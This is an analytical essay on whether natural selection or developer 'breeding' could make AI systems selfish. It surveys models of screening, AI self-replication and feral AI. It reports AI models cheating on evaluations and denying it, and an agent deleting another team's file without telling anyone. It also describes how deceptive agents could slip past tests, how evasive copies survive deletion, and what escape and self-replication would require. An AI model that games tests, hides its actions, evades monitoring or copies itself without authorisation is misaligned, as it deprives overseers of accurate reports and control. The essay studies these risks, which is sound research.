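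The larger difficulty is that Hendrycks stops using "fitness" to mean the rate at which a variant spreads. When he compares AIs with humans, he mostly uses it to mean being better at tasks, and he treats automation as a sign that natural selection favours AIs over people. But a worker who loses a job to an AI still exists and may have just as many children. Pocket calculators spread rapidly and do arithmetic far better than people, but they did not reduce the number of people.

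To displace humans, AIs would have to take something that people need and cannot replace. For example, when tractors and cars took over the work of horses, the number of horses fell because people had been breeding them for that work. Humans are not bred for employment, but they do need income, land and energy. If AIs did nearly all the work and also controlled those resources, they could harm people without competing with them the way two strains of bacteria do.

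Hendrycks could therefore make his case without claiming that natural selection favours AIs over humans. It would be enough if competition among AIs favoured selfish ones and those AIs gained control of resources that people need and could not take back. Neither condition follows from AIs being faster or cleverer than people.

### Would AIs evolve to be kind to people?

Natural selection can produce altruism as well as selfishness. Vampire bats feed group members that have failed to find blood, and worker bees die defending their hives. Hendrycks considers the main mechanisms proposed to explain such behaviour and argues that none would protect humans from AIs.

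Kin selection explains why animals help their relatives. According to Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, a gene for helping spreads when

rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper and b is the benefit to the recipient, both measured in offspring. Relatedness, r, measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene. It is 1/2 for full siblings, so helping a sibling pays if the sibling gains more than two offspring for each one the helper loses.

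Hendrycks argues that kin selection gives AIs no reason to help humans. He says that humans are more closely related to cows than to AIs, and would not want AIs to treat them as they treat cows. He states Hamilton's rule backwards, saying that the ratio of cost to benefit must be greater than relatedness, when it must be less. His comparison is also loose, because relatedness in the rule depends on shared copies of whatever causes the helping, not on overall similarity. His conclusion still holds, because a person carries no copy of whatever makes an AI helpful, so their relatedness is zero.

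Hendrycks is less convincing when he says that kin selection would make AIs favour one another over people. Two copies of the same model are as closely related as possible and might well favour each other. But models from rival companies may have little in common, and Hendrycks says elsewhere that an AI may do better by competing with dissimilar AIs than by colluding with them. Kin selection could therefore produce many rival families of AI, some of which might find human allies useful.

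Direct reciprocity can make it worthwhile to help someone who is likely to return the favour. Hendrycks thinks it will protect people only while they have something to offer AIs, and points out that humans rarely cooperate with ravens. In his lecture slides, he extends this argument to trade, which he expects to lose its value for AIs as they advance.

However, people could still trade with AIs that were better than them at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains from employing him, because it frees her time for legal work. AIs with limited computing power might likewise leave some tasks to people. This trade would end if running another AI cost less than keeping a person alive, or if AIs could take what people had instead of trading for it. So Hendrycks may be right about very advanced AIs, but their superior ability isn't enough to show that he is.

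Hendrycks dismisses indirect reciprocity, which works through reputation, for the same reason. But reputation can protect even those who have nothing to offer. Other AIs might distrust an AI that cheated people and refuse to deal with it, but only if they saw its treatment of people as a sign of how it would treat them. People seldom draw that inference from the treatment of farm animals. For example, hardly anyone refuses to do business with a company because its canteen serves factory-farmed chicken.

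Groups whose members cooperate can also defeat groups whose members don't, which biologists call group selection. Hendrycks replies that all-AI groups will defeat mixed groups unless the humans add something of value, and that group selection makes rival groups more vicious towards each other. For now, people add value because they own the companies, sign the contracts and repair the machines. Group selection, like direct reciprocity, protects people until AIs no longer need them.

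Finally, Hendrycks argues against relying on AIs to reason their way to morality. He says this would require three things to be true, and he doubts each of them: reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs will act on them. An AI that aimed to maximise pleasure might replace people with digital minds that use less energy. One that followed Immanuel Kant's ethics might refuse to kill or lie to people but disregard their happiness.

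This shows that moral reasoning is an unreliable safeguard, but AIs could also acquire decent values by learning from human writing, without discovering any moral truths. Hendrycks would have to reply that competition wears such values away. It might, but then the argument again depends on what people and markets reward.

### Cowen's objection, and two models

In April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 per cent but offered only verbal arguments, although biology and economics both have plenty of formal models. Cowen asked for a model with two assumptions.

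One assumption was that people will reproduce and recommend AIs that please them, at least at first. He doubted that this would favour ruthlessness, since few people look for it when they hire an assistant. His other assumption was that people can give AIs incentives through principal-agent contracts, which economists study and in which one party works for another but has its own interests. An AI might do less than it should under such a contract, but if it did nothing useful, people would stop investing in it and it would stop spreading.

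Hendrycks and Heylighen both expect selection to favour useful AIs, and Hendrycks puts usefulness first in his list of traits that spread. Heylighen expects this selection to produce submissive AI, but Hendrycks thinks it also rewards flattery and concealment. A model can show the conditions under which each would be right.

Harris built a model in which AIs design their successors and humans decide how much computing power each successor gets. Fitness need not rise, because an AI may design worse successors. But it approaches the highest level the AIs can reach if that level is finite and every AI has at least some fixed chance of leaving a copy of itself that goes on making exact copies. Harris then supposes that an AI's fitness is the sum of what it earns through real ability and what it earns by deceiving the people who evaluate it. Under the same conditions, evolution maximises both.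 If ability can earn at most 10 points and deception at most 3, an honest AI with 10 points will lose to an equally able deceiver with 13.

This supports Hendrycks's fear that AIs could spread by appearing useful as well as by being useful. But Harris assumes that deception gives AIs an advantage and that their skill at it can improve independently of their ability. The result would change if evaluators caught deceivers often enough to make deception a disadvantage. Harris suggests replacing human judgement with objective tests, which might still reward cheating on the tests but would not specifically reward deceiving people. The model also leaves out the possibility that AIs communicate with each other or respond to how people behave.

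Lo and Zhao come closer to what Cowen asked for. In their model, each unit of AI either spends a fraction c of its resources helping people or uses everything to copy itself. People reward units that they believe have helped, and they judge correctly with probability s. If the reward is a fraction B of what a unit normally earns, selection favours AIs that always help when

(2s − 1)B ≥ c

This resembles Hamilton's rule, with people's accuracy taking the place of relatedness. If helping uses 10 per cent of an AI's resources and people judge correctly nine times in ten, a reward of 12.5 per cent is enough. If they are right only six times in ten, the reward must be 50 per cent, and if they are guessing, no reward is large enough. Kindness to humans can therefore evolve without kinship, provided people can recognise and reward it.

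Even without such rewards, selection can favour helping people if they repair helpful AIs first. Copies of a model share the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and often the same data centres, so a single fault can stop them all. A family of AIs that sometimes helps will then recover better. But this favours only limited help. If faults occur in 2 per cent of training cycles and helping uses 10 per cent of resources, selection favours helping at most a fifth of the time. Once the AIs' own capacity for repair reaches about a fifth of what people can provide, selection favours no help at all.

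Lo and Zhao model human survival with a separate equation, in which helpful AI activity makes the human population grow and self-directed AI activity makes it shrink. If the two effects are equally strong and AI's influence grows without limit as AIs multiply, people need AIs to help more than half the time to survive. Selection for helping a fifth of the time would make AIs partly kind, but the human population would still dwindle towards zero if AIs could multiply faster than people even when humans didn't repair them.

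In this model, AIs that could not repair themselves at all could not wipe people out. A shrinking human population would repair fewer AIs, the AIs would collapse after the next few faults, and people would recover. When AIs could repair themselves, the outcome sometimes depended on luck. In one simulation, five faults during the first human generation held the AIs back long enough for a growing human population to make helping people worthwhile for the AIs, and people flourished. In another with the same starting point, only one fault occurred and the human population declined. People won within ten human generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 runs. That figure depends on numbers that Lo and Zhao chose for illustration, so it is not a forecast. They also assume that AI activity harms people if it doesn't help them, which is the part of Hendrycks's argument that most needs evidence.

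## Can developers breed selfishness out of AI?

Whether competition makes AI harmful depends on what people reward, and people have long rewarded harmlessness in animals. Dogs descend from wolves, but most are friendly because for thousands of years people have killed dogs that attacked humans or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich build their reply to Hendrycks on this case. Dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions: dogs differ in temperament, puppies take after their parents, and gentle dogs leave more offspring than vicious ones. Natural selection in Lewontin's sense has therefore produced both lions that kill cubs and Labradors, so knowing that AI meets the conditions isn't enough to predict which it will resemble.

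Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He uses a broad meaning, which includes selection by breeders, to show that AI evolves. But his evidence that natural selection tends to produce selfishness comes from animals such as lions and cuckoos, which evolved by blind, or unguided, selection. That evidence doesn't support the same claim about selection in the broad sense. Hendrycks does discuss artificial selection in an appendix, but he sets the distinction aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that populations evolve under both kinds of selection, but they think the kind of selection is crucial to which traits evolve.

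Hendrycks answers that competition dictates what developers choose. If so, their selection is guided in name only. Boudry and Friederich reply that ruthless competition between companies need not produce ruthless products, because customers who want safe AI will reward the companies that supply it, as airline passengers rewarded safe airlines. They add that even an army that wants a killer robot doesn't want one that might turn on its own side. If they are right about what customers and armies want, the remaining question is whether developers can breed for it.

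### How Darwinian is AI development?

In a 2009 book, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith devised a way to compare populations that all meet Lewontin's conditions but evolve in very different ways. He rated them on several scales and treated the ratings as coordinates in a "Darwinian space". One scale is how accurately offspring copy their parents. Another is how much an individual's success depends on its own characteristics instead of luck. He also considered whether a small change in an individual usually makes only a small difference to its fitness.

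Most wild animals and plants lie near one corner of this space because they vary in many small ways, copy themselves accurately but not perfectly, and succeed or fail largely because of their own features. Other populations barely qualify as Darwinian. Empires grow or collapse partly because of how they are organised, but they don't have offspring. Computer viruses spread at different rates, but most never mutate.

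Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is far from fully Darwinian. Engineers usually change a model because they expect the change to help, whereas mutations arise without regard to what an organism needs. A lion inherits its genes from two parents, but an AI company can borrow a technique from any competitor, so lines of descent are less distinct. Developers can also discard a design and start again, while natural selection mostly makes small changes to what already exists. Most importantly, people with some foresight decide which systems to keep.

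Some of these differences do nothing to make AI safer. Borrowing can spread harmful traits. Bacteria pass genes for antibiotic resistance to unrelated species, and a training method that happened to make models deceptive could spread to rival companies as easily as any other method. Starting from scratch prevents selfishness from building up slowly, but it allows a new trait to appear in a single release. Only foresight steers evolution where people want it to go, and only if developers can predict or observe what their changes do.

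Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems are largely opaque to the engineers who build them, but they answer that breeders were in the same position for most of history. Breeders knew nothing about DNA and still produced docile dogs, although they also had accidents, such as potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. Opacity doesn't stop a breeder from directing selection, but it limits the breeder to choosing by visible traits. Darwin made this point in a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote: "Man can act only on external and visible characters", whereas nature can act on "the whole machinery of life".

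### How good does the screening have to be?

The example of the 100 agents illustrates this restriction. Ten of them had weaker constraints, and companies copied those ten 1.2 times as often as the rest. If companies test every agent in each round and delete a quarter of those with weaker constraints, the fitness of the weakly constrained agents falls to 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9, below the strict agents' fitness of 1. The weakly constrained agents' share then drops from 10 per cent to 9.1 per cent after one round, 3.7 per cent after ten and 1.3 per cent after twenty.

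More generally, if weaker constraints give an advantage a, and screening removes a fraction d of the agents that have them, the trait declines when

(1 + a)(1 − d) < 1

If companies copy weakly constrained agents 20 per cent more often than strict ones, screening again has to catch more than one in six of them to make the trait rarer. That threshold rises to a third if weakly constrained agents are copied 1.5 times as often, and to half if they are copied twice as often. Screening also has to tell the two kinds apart. If a test catches a quarter of the weakly constrained agents but also wrongly rejects a tenth of the strict ones, both kinds have a fitness of 0.9 and the trait stays at 10 per cent.

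This calculation assumes that the test is equally likely to catch every weakly constrained agent. If one of the ten instead behaves perfectly in tests and breaks the rules only in real use, screening never removes it or its copies. They still multiply by 1.2 each round, while the other nine agents and their copies dwindle. The total share of weakly constrained agents falls from 10 to about 8 per cent over the first six rounds, so the screening seems to work. Then the share rises, and after 25 rounds the copies of that single agent make up just over half the population. By then, the test can catch fewer than one agent in 200, so a company that judged its progress by test results would think it had almost solved the problem.

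An agent that hides by obeying the rules whenever someone might be watching may lose some of the benefit of breaking them, so its fitness might be 1.05 instead of 1.2. It would still spread, only more slowly, because any advantage over strict agents compounds if the test never catches the agents that have it. Whether developers can domesticate AI therefore depends mainly on detection. They can still succeed if they miss most of the offenders in any one round, provided that no group of offenders escapes every time.

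### Traits that breeders want or overlook

Even perfect detection would remove only the traits that developers wanted to remove. Boudry and Friederich use "domesticated" to mean that people control which variants reproduce, and they stress that it doesn't mean "safe". People bred some dogs to fight, and breeds such as the American Bully XL can endanger even their owners. An army could likewise breed AI systems to be as lethal as possible without losing control of their reproduction.

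Commercial developers also release systems with dangerous abilities. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's Critical level of cybersecurity capability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), with the right tools and access the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful use before the release. The model was fully domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense, but people's safety depended on how well those protections worked.

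This does not contradict their main claim, which is only about whether selection will make AI selfish. In a popular account of the paper, Boudry writes that Friederich now worries less about evolution producing selfish AI but still worries about other disasters. Boudry, by contrast, takes evolutionary scenarios more seriously than before.

Breeders can also change animals without meaning to. Darwin called this unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best and gradually alter the breed. He distinguished it from methodical selection, in which a breeder aims at a particular result. Users of AI select unconsciously. Someone who returns to the chatbot that praised his business plan isn't trying to breed flatterers, but a developer who keeps whatever brings customers back may end up with them. Flattery persists in at least one recent model. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored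 17.0 per cent for sycophancy in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by an AI security company, though the score doesn't show whether users' preferences caused the behaviour.

Boudry and Friederich discuss a similar case, the cocker spaniel. They think it is gratuitous to say that spaniel genes trick breeders into copying them by producing floppy ears and fluffy fur, because breeders want those traits and get them. But a person who asks for advice and gets flattery does not get what he wants, even if he enjoys it. Their account of culture fits this case better. They say that when people copy ideas and habits without much reflection, selection is relatively blind, and things that work against people's interests, such as superstitions and addictions, can spread. By that standard, selection by users is partly blind too. Developers can counteract this by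 testing for flattery, if they are willing to lose the customers that flattery attracts.

Breeding may also fail to remove instincts inherited from wild ancestors. Boudry points out that dogs still sometimes bite and cattle still struggle at slaughter, after thousands of years of domestication. He suggests that AI developers aim for something more like the cow in Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, which wants to be eaten and recommends cuts of its own shoulder. AI has no wild ancestors, though it may pick up human motives from the writing it learns from.

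### Can AI hide its motives from the breeder?

Unlike a dog, which doesn't know what its breeder is looking for, an AI that understood its own situation might work this out and act meek until the tests were over. Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish AI with such understanding would try to subvert its own domestication, and they report that developers are widely expected to build AIs with this understanding because they will be more powerful. But they suspect the objection is circular, because an AI would hide its selfishness only if it was already selfish, and the evolutionary argument was supposed to explain that selfishness.

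They add that this kind of deception would count as Darwinian only if AI systems became slightly more selfish over many generations and developers never responded effectively. They know of no compelling reason to expect that.

The charge of circularity is unfair, because Hendrycks needs to claim only that concealment lets selfishness spread. Selection explains why a variant becomes common, not how it first arose, and in the example one selfish agent out of 100 was enough to start the spread. That agent might have been an accident of training, or it might have had an ordinary goal and hidden it from developers who would have changed it, which is the kind of behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts. Boudry and Friederich leave instrumental convergence outside the scope of their paper, so they have not ruled out that the first selfish systems could arise this way.

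Concealment can also evolve without any intention to deceive. Farmers who weeded rice fields by hand pulled up the barnyard grass, a common weed, that they could tell apart from rice, and the plants they missed produced the next generation. Over many generations, some kinds of barnyard grass came to look so much like young rice that even experienced farmers struggled to find them. This happened gradually while people were trying to get rid of the weed, so Boudry and Friederich are too quick to dismiss such a build-up. AI developers have some advantages over those farmers, because they can change their tests without warning and study what happens inside a model as well as how it behaves.

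Current models already conceal some of what they do, or at least fail to report it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for cheating when it measures what models can do, and *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that it found cheating in all of these evaluations. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, describes a set of cybersecurity tasks on which all five models AISI tested cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. A system can have a reason to do this without any wish to survive. If it is trying only to complete its task, and admitting a forbidden shortcut would mean failing, it has a reason to hide the shortcut. Some of the denials may have been mistakes rather than lies, but either way they would have misled a developer who relied on asking the models.

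Models can also reason about the tests themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for when a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. Six days after releasing the model, OpenAI revised the card to add that a lack of observed failures does not prove that the model is reliable in other settings.

### What developers have done so far

In September 2026 OpenAI acted much as the comparison with dog breeding would predict. After internal tests, it dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but less honest about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without asking users for permission. It also sometimes used outside tools even when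 this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, and the title of Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes its explanation.

The decision shows that a leading company can detect such traits and give up a more capable product because of them, even under strong competition. Hendrycks's claim that competition dictates what developers choose therefore has at least one exception. But Zeff describes it as a rare case, and the tests could catch only faults that the model didn't hide. The faults also got worse as the model became more capable, so OpenAI's own training had produced the traits it then had to screen out. If this keeps happening, developers will have to screen every new model successfully.

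OpenAI's next model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out seven weeks later and cheated less often than any other model in Gray Swan's test. The test gives AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which they cheat. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary the agent should respect, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

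| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These differences suggest that developers can greatly reduce cheating while still building capable agents. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5. The figures are imprecise (the plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent), but not enough to explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

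The table gives less reason for confidence in developers as a group, because two companies released models that cheated in more than half the runs. In the example of the 100 agents, a company that didn't screen out agents with weaker constraints would let those agents multiply by 1.2 each round, however carefully its competitors screened their own. Customers could still stop the trait from spreading by avoiding that company's agents. Gray Swan measures how often models cheat, not how many customers they win or how many successors copy them, so its results can't show whether selection is reducing cheating across the market.

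The results are also weak evidence about selfishness as Boudry and Friederich define it, which requires an AI to treat its own continued existence as an unconditional goal. An agent that deletes another team's file is reckless, but it may not care whether it survives. A low score is ambiguous too, because a model might behave well only when it recognises a test. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so they don't end up in training data, but this can't stop a model from noticing that a task looks artificial.

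Measured rates of cheating can also depend heavily on how closely people look. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis et al., 2026) compares its results with two earlier audits of cybersecurity tests, which found cheating in 0.3 per cent of logs and 3.4 per cent of successful runs. The researchers tested 22 models and checked all 1,518 runs individually. When the models had no instruction against cheating, they cheated in 37.1 per cent of successful runs. The earlier audits covered different models, so closer checking may explain only part of the difference.

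Kouremetis also tested whether warnings helped. The tendency to cheat fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent as the instructions became stricter, but four models sometimes cheated more after a warning. The cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the computer systems that ran the test. These models were responding to instructions rather than being bred. But a developer who screened only for web searches could favour the same shift by keeping models that cheated in ways the screening didn't cover.

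## Could AI systems start to reproduce and evolve without human control?

A developer who finds that a model cheats can retrain it or stop copying it, but only while developers decide which systems get copied. In an April 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call this the breeder scenario. They contrast it with an ecosystem scenario, in which AI systems compete in an open environment and those that spread best become common whether or not anyone wants them. Boudry and Friederich describe the move from the first scenario to the second as "going feral". A domesticated population goes feral when it regains control of its own reproduction, as pigs do when they escape from a farm and breed in the woods.

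To evolve, AI systems need something that works like genes. Model weights could fill this role, and so could an AI agent's system prompt (standing instructions it receives before any task), tools, stored memories and adapters (small add-on sets of weights that some agents have). People can copy and change each of these and keep the versions that work better, as some already do. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes two programs, Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, that improve prompts by repeated variation and selection. It also describes AutoML-Zero, which started from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered some core ideas of machine learning.

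AI systems could also inherit traits in ways that animals can't. A blacksmith's children don't inherit the strong arms he got from hammering, but an agent's copies could inherit what it has learned if someone, or the agent itself, writes the lesson into the prompt or weights the copies start from. An agent that lacks a skill might also find working code for it in a public library, whereas an animal lineage would need a series of lucky mutations. Both possibilities mean that a feral population could adapt in fewer generations than bacteria need, though neither takes control away from people.

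Müller and colleagues expect danger well before AI matches human intelligence. They give the example of the rabies virus, which has no brain but changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. They add that today's language models can already exploit people's desire for affection. Rabies shows that an unintelligent replicator can harm an intelligent host, but not that it can defeat one, since the virus has never come close to wiping out humanity. Their argument for catastrophe is that AI and people draw on the same resources, so an efficient self-replicating system would eventually take some that people need to live.

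### Evolution inside a computer

Part of the evidence for the ecosystem scenario comes from small digital worlds. In 1990 the ecologist Tom Ray wrote Tierra, a simulated computer with about thirty instructions, which he chose so that a program would usually still run after a random change. According to *The Artificial Life Lesson*, he started it with one program, eighty instructions long, that only copied itself into free memory. Ray set no goal for the programs. Each one got slices of processor time, and a "reaper" deleted programs when memory filled up.

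Within hours, some descendants had shrunk to forty-five instructions. Then parasites appeared that had lost their copying instructions and used a neighbour's instead. Hosts evolved resistance, and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. Cooperative programs arose later, and cheats invaded them. All of this arose from copying with errors in a limited memory, without anyone designing it.

Unlike Tierra, a later experiment in Avida, a similar digital world, had a rule that its programs could break. Joel Lehman and colleagues recorded it in a collection of anecdotes from digital evolution researchers. The biologist and computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop his organisms from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation arose, the software moved the mutant to a separate test environment, measured how fast it copied itself, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.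 Replication rates rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the inputs used in the test environment.

Ofria then gave the organisms the same kinds of input in the test as outside it. They evolved to randomize whether they performed the tasks that sped up their replication, so some passed the test by luck and replicated faster afterwards. He finally prevented this by tracking replication rates down each line of descent in the main environment and removing any organism as soon as it replicated faster than its ancestors.

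These organisms could not plan or understand a test, but the rule gave an advantage to any mutant that happened to behave differently during one. Richards (2026), in *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, found something similar without any prohibition. He started with random 32-byte programs, and self-replication arose from mutation and chance interactions. When he added a penalty for running, programs more often evolved to stop early while the software was checking their answers to a maths problem, but to keep running when they had a chance to copy themselves.

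*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, argues from such cases and from antibiotic resistance that imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help organisms escape that control. It concludes that human control over AI reproduction must be absolute.

AI copies that evade deletion can come to dominate a population even as it shrinks. Suppose a million unauthorised copies of an AI are running, and 100 of them have a variation that makes them harder to find. Each week defenders delete 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones, and every survivor then makes one more copy. After three weeks, about eight ordinary copies and 100 evasive ones remain. The evasive copies' share has risen from 0.01 per cent to more than 90 per cent, but the population has fallen from a million to about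 108. If defenders could delete 60 per cent of the evasive copies each week, those would die out too.

Imperfect control therefore fails only if some variant reproduces fast enough to replace the copies it loses. Smallpox vaccination eradicated the virus without ever reaching everyone. But a large surviving population keeps producing new variants, and any one of them might reproduce fast enough.

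### A market without a breeder

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an evolutionary experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model far more complex than programs of a few dozen instructions. In each run, twenty agents answered one arithmetic question per round for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts. Each began with 1,000 credits and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the software replaced it with a new agent that used a rewritten prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

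In one market a wrong answer cost 500 credits, so an agent had to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token (a word or part of a word that the model writes) cost one credit. An agent that wrote 309 tokens per question, the average at the start, would lose 209 credits a round and go bankrupt in the fifth.

Average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent in the first market. In the second, it fell from 37 to 10 per cent, and the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version without payments, in which the software removed two agents at random each round. Accuracy in that version rose from 38 to 67 per cent, though this could be due to chance. Rewriting prompts therefore can't explain the fall in the second market, because on its own it tended, if anything, to make agents more accurate.

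This happened because models do sums better when they write out their working. Agents that wrote more were usually more accurate, with a correlation of 0.82. Because of this correlation, the covariance between fitness and accuracy in the Price equation was negative in the second market, even though fitness there depended only on tokens. The agents could not have planned this, because the researchers didn't tell them about the payments or give them any feedback, and they had no memory of earlier rounds.

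People still wrote the payment rules, and a real customer would soon notice that nine in ten answers were wrong. The result is more worrying for qualities that customers can't easily check, such as whether an agent avoids shortcuts that harm third parties. Market competition could eliminate such qualities without anyone deciding to.

### What the two sides disagree about

Boudry published his answer to Müller and colleagues as an online essay. Quillette published another version, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and PNAS printed a condensed one, *Domesticated, not feral*, in July 2026. Like Müller and colleagues, he would ban the release of self-replicating agents. He also thinks some AI systems will probably go feral one day, through accident or malice. But he denies that AI development is close to that point, or that reaching it would mean the end of humanity.

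Much of the dispute is about what counts as a breeder. Müller and colleagues argue that where people can freely download and modify a model's weights, the result looks more like an ecosystem than a breeding program. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for engagement, and criminals for skill at attack. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that medieval dogs and crops stayed domesticated even though they also had thousands of independent breeders and no central plan. The breeders' varied tastes made it less likely that one type would take over. He adds that if criminals breed a dangerous AI, the harm comes from what the criminals want, just as the harm of cigarettes comes from tobacco companies pursuing profit.

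He is right that selection by a criminal with a purpose isn't blind. But his description doesn't fit the simulated market, because nobody in it wanted inaccurate agents. A payment rule that people set up and then leave alone falls somewhere between deliberate breeding and the undirected evolution in Tierra.

The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks an AI agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests whether the new version is better. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem because the agents improve their own ability to write code, with no fixed end point. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, because people chose the coding tests that determine which agents have offspring. On the facts as both sides describe them, Boudry's argument is stronger.

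Müller and colleagues' stronger argument is that farmers breed cows for milk, which doesn't help a cow escape, whereas developers breed AI for cognitive ability, which might. Boudry objects that programmers have improved chess computers for decades without making them harder to control. He says a desire to dominate has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Chess computers do show that ability doesn't create a motive, but they can only choose moves. Developers now want agents to have skills, such as finding flaws in software, that an agent would need to escape. Boudry's objection also concerns AI's motives, whereas Müller and colleagues worry mainly about what AI could do once selection favoured escape.

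They disagree about deception in the same way. Müller and colleagues say that deception, wherever it comes from, gives an AI leverage over people that could help it replicate. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that deception in biology serves the deceiver's own reproduction. A moth with misleading wing markings doesn't know what it is doing, but its genes spread because the markings work. He argues that nothing similar happens when a chatbot misleads a user, because its future copies don't depend on the outcome. That is true of most single conversations, but less true over many versions of a model if developers keep the versions that users rate most highly.

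Boudry expects that feral AI would start an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. He argues that obedient AIs would help to hunt down the feral ones, and that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. A reader commenting on his essay supported him, suggesting that a feral AI might keep many of the traits its breeders gave it, just as feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them.

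However, a parasite that kills its last host dies with it, so natural selection can favor sparing hosts without favoring restraint for its own sake. Feral AI would similarly depend on people as long as they supplied its electricity and chips. The comparison is therefore reassuring for now, but it would not be if AI could supply these things for itself. Boudry acknowledges that humans, who did not depend on any one kind of prey, drove several large species to extinction, but he answers that those animals had no clever allies, whereas people would have domesticated AIs to help them.

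Müller and colleagues argue that with so much at stake, governments should act on the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry replies that precaution can also do harm. He says that when several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine because of blood clots, they left people exposed to a disease that caused far more clots than the vaccine did. Since both sides would ban self-replicating agents, this disagreement matters mainly for measures that would also slow useful AI.

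### What a feral population would need

Experiments can partly show how close AI systems are to reproducing and evolving without human control. A population of AI systems would persist without human help only if each running copy, on average, set up at least one more before it ran out of money or somebody removed it. Each system would have to be able to copy itself, buy or steal computing power, and survive attempts to remove it. For the population to evolve as well, the systems would have to differ in ways that their copies inherited.

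AI models have already copied themselves in some experiments. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI systems replicated without being explicitly told to, and a 2026 study in which models made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. UK AISI's RepliBench splits the problem into 86 tasks in 20 families. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the first five models tested, scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the families when given ten attempts at each task.

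If every attempt has the same chance of success, a model with only a 7 per cent chance of passing a task will pass it at least once in ten tries about half the time. It would pass four such tasks in a row, with one try at each, about once in 50,000 attempts. But software can easily try again, and a population needs only a few successes to get started. UK AISI says that passing all the separate tasks would not prove that a model could replicate from start to finish.

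The same tests suggest that computing power was harder to get. The models could start copies on rented cloud computers, but they struggled with the identity checks that many companies require of new customers. The evidence on income is weaker. For safety, RepliBench simulates payment processors and cloud providers where it can, so its results can't show whether an AI could earn enough to pay real bills month after month.

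Inherited variation is the easiest condition to meet. The agents in the simulated market had it, although the experimenters' software did the copying. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) give the example of Continual Harness, a system in which an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory while it works. They propose that regulators ask not only how capable an agent's underlying model is, but also "Can this system become a lineage?" An agent that can save its changes, start new copies and reach the internet deserves more scrutiny than an equally capable one that can't.

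Surviving removal has been harder for AI systems. In RepliBench, models had trouble setting up copies that would keep running reliably. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which agents faced termination because their computer cluster was short of resources. In the worst failures, agents copied themselves aggressively and used far more resources than they needed, but did not respond effectively to the threat. Outside a test, such behaviour would probably attract attention quickly.

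In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity ability broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Although they escaped, they were not a self-sustaining population.

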